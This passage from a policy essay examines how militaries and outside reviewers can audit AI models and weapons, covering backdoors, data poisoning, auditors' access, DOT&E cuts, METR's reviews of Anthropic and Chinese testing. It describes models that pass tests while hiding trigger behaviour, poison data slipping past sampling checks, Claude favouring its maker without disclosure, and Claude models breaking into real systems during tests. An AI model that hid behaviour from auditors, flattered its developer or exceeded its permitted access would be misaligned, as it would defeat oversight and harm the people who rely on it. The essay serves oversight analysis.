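Neither result is evidence of a backdoor. Anyone could exploit DeepSeek's weakness, and the simplest explanation is that the company put less effort into safety training. British inspectors similarly attributed the flaws in Huawei's code to carelessness. A competent attacker would want a model to do well on ordinary tests and misbehave only when given a secret signal. If honest and sabotaged models are about equally likely to score poorly, neither a poor score nor a good one should change anyone's suspicions.

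A model that treats one group of users worse is more suspicious, because its behaviour depends on who the user appears to be. Booz Allen, for example, found that Chinese models wrote less secure code for apparent US government users. But training can produce such differences without anyone intending them. Qureshi summarises an interview in which the researcher Owain Evans described asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. Claude did not disclose this bias, which favours its maker, but the bias may well have come from something incidental in the training data. To show that someone planted a behaviour, an investigator would need evidence about how the developer trained the model, such as the examples that taught the behaviour and a record of who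 added them.

American policymakers have begun to take account of these limits. The November report by two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That is a good reason for better tests, but it also means that passing ordinary evaluations does not prove an American model trustworthy. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues against both banning advanced Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

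### Three levels of access

How much an auditor can establish depends heavily on what the developer hands over.

| | Queries only | Open weights | Training data, code and logs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually has it? | A customer of a closed model | Anyone who downloads the model | The developer, or a state that can compel the developer |
| What can the auditor examine? | Answers to chosen inputs | The model's internal activity, and how it responds to further training | The examples it learned from, and who changed them |
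| What is easiest to find? | Poor accuracy and weak safeguards | Signs that the model recognises a test | The likely source of a known fault |
| What may escape? | Behaviour behind an unknown trigger | The same, if the tools misread the activity | Data that looks harmless, and traits from another model |
| Could the supplier change the model after the audit? | Yes | Not the auditor's own copy | Not if the auditor keeps the final weights |
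| Who can repeat the audit? | Other customers, while the version is available | Anyone | Only people with the same permission |

Auditors who have a model's weights, rather than only the ability to query it, can already use most of the tools for looking inside it. Access to the weights also lets rival experts check each other's findings. Training records help most once somebody suspects a fault, because an auditor can then look for the examples that caused it. They help less in proving that a model has no hidden behaviour.

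The developer of a large model has all of this access but still cannot offer proof. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, unknown misalignment throughout its models is "very unlikely". For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as a backdoor does, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that such behaviour may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A ministry that audited the same model with the same records would probably have to qualify its conclusion in a similar way.

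### Would a controlling state use its access?

A state that can order a developer to open its files could be the best-informed auditor in the table. No government is publicly known to have used training data, code and logs together to look for hidden behaviour in a military model. Armed forces would have reasons to keep such an audit secret, so one may have taken place without being disclosed.

The nearest public example is TC260-003, a 2024 Chinese technical standard for companies that offer generative AI to the public. It has them check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The standard shows that a state can make developers inspect their data, but the checks are mainly for content that Chinese rules forbid and were not designed to find backdoors. If a collection of millions of documents included 250 poisoned ones, a sample of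 4,000 would most likely contain none of them, and the collection could still pass with 160 unacceptable items in the sample.

Timing also limits the state's power. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that nobody can reconstruct a training record afterwards, because running the process again gives a different model. A ministry that takes control of a supplier after training gets only the logs the engineers happened to keep. It would do better to specify the records it wants in a contract before training starts, but an ordinary customer with a large budget could ask for the same.

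Access to the training process also makes tampering possible, since officials who can inspect the data may be able to add to it. For the state's own army, the risk comes from disloyal insiders. A foreign buyer has to consider that the government vouching for the model could have tampered with it, and would want to inspect the records independently.

### Models taught by other models

Even perfect records from one developer may not trace a model back to its origins. A model made by distillation, which means training it on another model's answers, depends on that other model as well as on the answers. Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, without any training, and the merged model inherits something from each. An auditor would have to trace every earlier model, and the companies that built them may be in different countries and may regard their methods as trade secrets.

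The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, some Chinese developers, like the army researchers who used GPT-3.5, have no records of how the model they drew on was built. A Western company that adapts a Chinese model has the same gap in its records.

The German experiment shows that reading the teacher's answers is not enough to detect what a student model will learn from them, since the lists contained only numbers. This hidden transfer seems to need a teacher and a student that started as copies of the same model. It is therefore unlikely between GPT-3.5 and an unrelated Chinese model, though the student could still learn plain errors from the answers. Hidden transfer is a more realistic concern within one country's industry, where many firms may adapt the same open-weight model and train their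 versions on each other's output.

A ministry could avoid most of these problems by training the drone's vision model from random starting values on its own pictures. The model would then not be built on any earlier model, and the ministry could keep a complete log. Engineers usually start from a public model such as YOLOv8 because it already recognises edges, wheels and vehicles, so they need far fewer labelled images of tanks. Starting from scratch would take many more images, some of them from contractors whom the ministry would have to check, and the finished drone might well be worse at recognising tanks.

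## Who can report that a military system is not safe to use

Suppose the ministry's examiners find that, over snow, the drone mistakes one civilian lorry in fifty for a tank. An examiner who fears losing a job or a contract may leave this out of the report. Even an honest report may achieve nothing if it goes only to the office that bought the drone. The audit can protect people only if the examiner is free to report the failure and someone who reads the report can keep the drone out of service or restrict its use.

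In a hypothetical example, one drone design in five is dangerous, tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones, and safe designs always pass. If testers report every failure, about 5% of the designs that pass are dangerous. If testers are pressured into reporting half of the failures as passes, the figure rises to 13%. Perfect tests would lower it only to 11% if half of the failures were still reported as passes. A ministry in this position would gain more from protecting its testers than from giving them better tools.

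### Who can refuse in Washington

Four American bodies can examine military equipment without answering to the programme that buys it.

| Body | Who can remove its head? | Who receives its findings? | What can it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office (DOT&E) | The president | The defence secretary and Congress, and until 2026 the public | Full production of a major system, but only until it has reported |
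| Pentagon inspector general | The president | The secretary and Congress, and often the public | Nothing |
| GAO | Congress | Congress, and usually the public | Nothing |
| Congress | Voters, one member at a time | Anyone, except after closed sessions | Any purchase, by refusing the money |

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the scandals behind this decision included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The armed services had been judging weapons they themselves wanted to buy. The new director would report directly to the defence secretary and Congress.

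The services still run most of the tests. DOT&E checks that their plans are adequate, confirms that the tests took place and evaluates the results, according to the watchdog group POGO. The law requires it to oversee the largest programmes and lets the director add others. A major weapon cannot enter full production until the director has reported on it, but the report need not be favourable. In 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on the Sergeant York, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it because of further poor test results.

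The Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, shows why testers need protection. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who pressed for realistic tests of the vehicle in the 1980s, later wrote that the Army had filled its fuel tanks with water and fired unusually weak rockets at it. According to Defense News (2026), Army officials allegedly misled Congress about the Bradley's performance, and in 1986 Congress gave DOT&E responsibility for live-fire testing, in which crews shoot real weapons at the equipment. The Army later rearranged the Bradley's ammunition and added liners to catch fragments.

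Oversight also worked in the recent case of IVAS, a software-heavy headset that Microsoft developed for the Army to display maps and sensor images in front of a soldier's eyes. In April 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.9 billion on headsets that soldiers might not want to use. DOT&E reported that soldiers in a later operational test had headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress refused $400 million for thousands of headsets and provided $40 million to improve the design.

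### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%, and ended its contractor support. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Pentagon justified this as saving $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. (Warren's letter uses a higher starting figure, 126, from the same review.) The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of that drop is harmless because some programmes were cancelled or merged, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Even so, the number of programmes per post rose from about three before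 the cuts to almost four after the partial recovery in staffing.

Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They had just lost most of their colleagues, so they had a reason to stress the damage, and GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But staff also lost access to test data for about two months, which limited what the office could check regardless of any bias in their accounts.

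DOT&E's coverage is weakest for fast-track programmes, which use a purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of these roughly 110 programmes. Its staff worry that the services may choose this route to avoid certain tests. The Army developed the IVAS headset this way, and DOT&E's findings about nausea reached Congress because the headset was under its oversight. An AI-guided drone that the Army wanted quickly might never come under that oversight.

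*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who said Hegseth made the cuts partly because the office planned to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence project. The Pentagon said it was removing redundant work, but it has refused to release any analysis behind the decision, according to an October 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Warren. If the sources are right, the office lost most of its staff partly because it planned to do what the law requires. Even if they are wrong, testers who have read the story may hesitate to add the next favoured project to its oversight list.

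By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also taken DOT&E's annual reports off the public part of its website. According to Defense News, an official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This is a serious argument, since it would help an enemy to know that a drone fails over snow. It is weaker for reports that have been public for years, because any foreign intelligence service will have saved them. In August POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's site, though no longer linked, and republished them.

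A ministry could publish the verdict on a weapon and keep secret the exact conditions under which it fails. American law already requires an unclassified version for Congress, so most of the editing must be done whether or not the verdict is published.

### Auditors without the power to stop anything

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments. They have broad access to records, but the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Their offices continued to work, and their successors may be just as rigorous, though they know they could also be dismissed.

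GAO is better protected because it belongs to Congress, but it can only make recommendations. In December 2025 it made 13 on the Pentagon's testing policies, one of which amounted to involving testers early. According to GAO, the Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Senator Warren's office says that neither the department nor the services had carried out any of the 13 by August 2026.

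Congress, which can refuse money, also responded to the cuts by requiring the Pentagon to request enough funding for DOT&E to do its job. Warren and her colleagues say the department is not meeting this requirement. Members who want an expensive project in their own state may prefer not to challenge the department. When several bodies oversee the military, there are several ways for a bad test result to reach someone who can act on it, but each depends on somebody being willing to make a political effort.

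Suppliers may know about a failure before any of these bodies, and they have the most to lose by reporting it. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. The bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to tell the department who can access a model's weights and training, and to report any sabotage, evasion of safeguards or actions the model took unprompted. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

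Like China's 48-hour rule, the bill would require suppliers to report problems to the state, but it would cover only those with large military contracts. The seven-day deadline would start when a company discovers that a problem is "material", so a company with an awkward finding could delay reporting by continuing to study it. The reports would go to the Pentagon, which chose the model. If the Pentagon wanted to keep using it, Congress might not hear about the problem unless GAO or a committee asked.

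Companies can speak up on their own. Anthropic did so in the dispute that ended with its exclusion, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments. Its work concerns commercial models rather than weapons, but large language models of this kind now run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

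*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. The review relied entirely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove passages, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

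Jurkovic and colleagues could accept a company's conclusion while rejecting much of its reasoning, which the company is unlikely to do itself. The reasoning matters to a buyer. If a model is safe chiefly because it cannot do much harm, the conclusion does not carry over to a more capable version, which armies generally want. But the reviewers could not check whether the company's internal report was complete, because they had nothing to compare it with.

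An outsider's request can also lead a company to find something it has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests but overlooked another set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff noticed the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth break-in in it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

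Anthropic has since given outside reviewers more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. In November, after seeing extensive non-public data, METR contradicted the company on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

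METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that its reviewers found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk and disclose whether they depended on hidden evidence, so readers know how far they are taking METR's word. The reviewers who had read a single document had far weaker evidence but could publish everything they wrote. Auditors of a secret weapon would face even tighter limits than METR did on what they could publish.

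METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee in September about AI agents that had broken into outside systems (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*), but METR cannot stop a company from releasing a model or an army from using one. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while companies make few standardised claims that an outsider could prove false, and while nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The claim about lorries in snow is much easier to audit, because anyone who has the drone can repeat the test in snow.

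### Auditors by the end of the year

On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies had signed with President Trump in September.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An audit needs stated criteria, so the auditors may have little to examine the companies against in January. They may also depend on the companies for their next contract, much as the laboratories that issue security certificates depend on sellers. Britain's Huawei oversight board could publish an unfavourable verdict every year without Huawei's permission. The new auditors' value to an army will depend largely on whether they can do the same.

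The commitment also leaves out four of the eight companies that agreed in May to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection. The other four, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, are among the six it covers. The Pentagon could close this gap by requiring an independent audit in each contract.

### The Chinese army as its own examiner

When Xi Jinping reorganised the Chinese military in 2016, the new Equipment Development Department took charge of planning equipment, overseeing its testing and managing its purchase. Rules that took effect in February 2022 set out a sequence for new equipment: a performance test, a technical appraisal, a trial under combat-like conditions, approval for service, and further assessment once troops have it. This sequence is sound on paper. The last step could catch a fault that appears only in the drone's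 first winter.

If one department plans, tests and buys a drone, its chief has less incentive to report a failed test, because he would also have to explain a failed purchase. The Chinese army also has discipline inspectors and an audit office outside that department. Both report to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so they can take bad news directly to the person with the most power to act on it. If the commission ignores them, they can't appeal to an independent legislature.

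General Li Shangfu ran China's Equipment Development Department from 2017 to 2022. In July 2023 the department publicly asked for tips about corruption in procurement going back to October 2017. China dismissed Li as defence minister that autumn. In June 2024 the Communist Party expelled him for taking and giving bribes, and accused him of polluting the whole military equipment sector. The party did not say anyone had falsified a test, but a commander whose equipment the department approved in those years has reason to test it again.

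A central authority can also act on such discoveries. In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon describes fraud in the construction of ballistic missile silos and judges that the investigation probably led the Rocket Force to repair them. If so, the purge removed officers and also improved the equipment. However, this account comes from a rival's intelligence, and the investigation seems to have come years after the silos were built.

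In September 2024, however, American officials said that a Chinese nuclear-powered attack submarine of the newest type had sunk beside a pier at Wuhan a few months earlier. Satellite images had shown floating cranes at the spot. China did not announce the loss. Xi may well have heard of it within hours, so the silence is evidence about what outsiders can learn but not much evidence about what commanders knew.

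### Doubts in Chinese military writing

Chinese officers and defence researchers discuss the weaknesses of AI in print. Sam Bresnick of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, read dozens of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers worried about poor military data, vulnerable networks and AI systems that commanders could not understand or trust. In July 2025 an essay in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, warned that armed humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately or by accident.

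These doubts resemble American ones and are evidence against the idea that officials in a closed system cannot voice concern. But a general warning about opaque AI is much safer to publish than a finding that a drone, identified by name and factory, failed its trial. The army publishes many tenders and some contract awards but no equivalent of DOT&E's annual reports. Outsiders can often see what it ordered without learning whether the product worked, and they cannot count the systems its testers rejected.

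Newer CSET research suggests that China's army may need independent testers more than most armies do. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article reprinted by QOSHE, draws on thousands of procurement requests from the previous three years. The researchers say that China's leaders do not trust the army's chain of command, and that the army may be tempted to use AI decision aids in place of its inexperienced officers. Those officers would have to notice when the AI's advice was bad. Realistic tests would also be harder because the army has little combat experience and lacks many of the data sets it would need to train models.

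### How quickly an army can stop

Supporters of central control can fairly point out that a single authority can stop the use of a dangerous system without waiting for a committee. China's aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the type's second fatal crash. The United States followed on 13 March. But the aircraft was American, so the Chinese regulator had less reason than the American one to protect its maker, and might have taken longer to ground a Chinese aircraft.

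Armed forces are hierarchies in both countries, so the American military can also stop using a system quickly. It grounded its V-22 Osprey aircraft on 6 December 2023, a week after a crash off Japan killed eight people. A crash is obvious without anyone having to report it. But when a drone hits the wrong lorry far behind enemy lines, there may be no witness whom the army will listen to, and the army cannot order a stop until it learns of the error. State ownership of the supplier does not make that news arrive sooner or reduce the number of people with a reason to play it down.

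The push for speed also puts pressure on testers. According to QOSHE, Hegseth has told the Pentagon to take a "wartime approach to blockers" that delay military AI. Some blockers are pointless paperwork, and people also die when a good weapon arrives late. But on a schedule, a tester's request for another month of winter trials looks much the same as a delay caused by lost paperwork.

A ministry can measure whether failure reports reach the official who decides on fielding. It could give its testers ten drones with known faults, without telling them or the programme office about the faults, then compare how many failures the testers recorded with how many the official heard about. If the testers recorded eight and the official heard of three, the ministry would need to change who writes the testers' appraisals before buying them better equipment.
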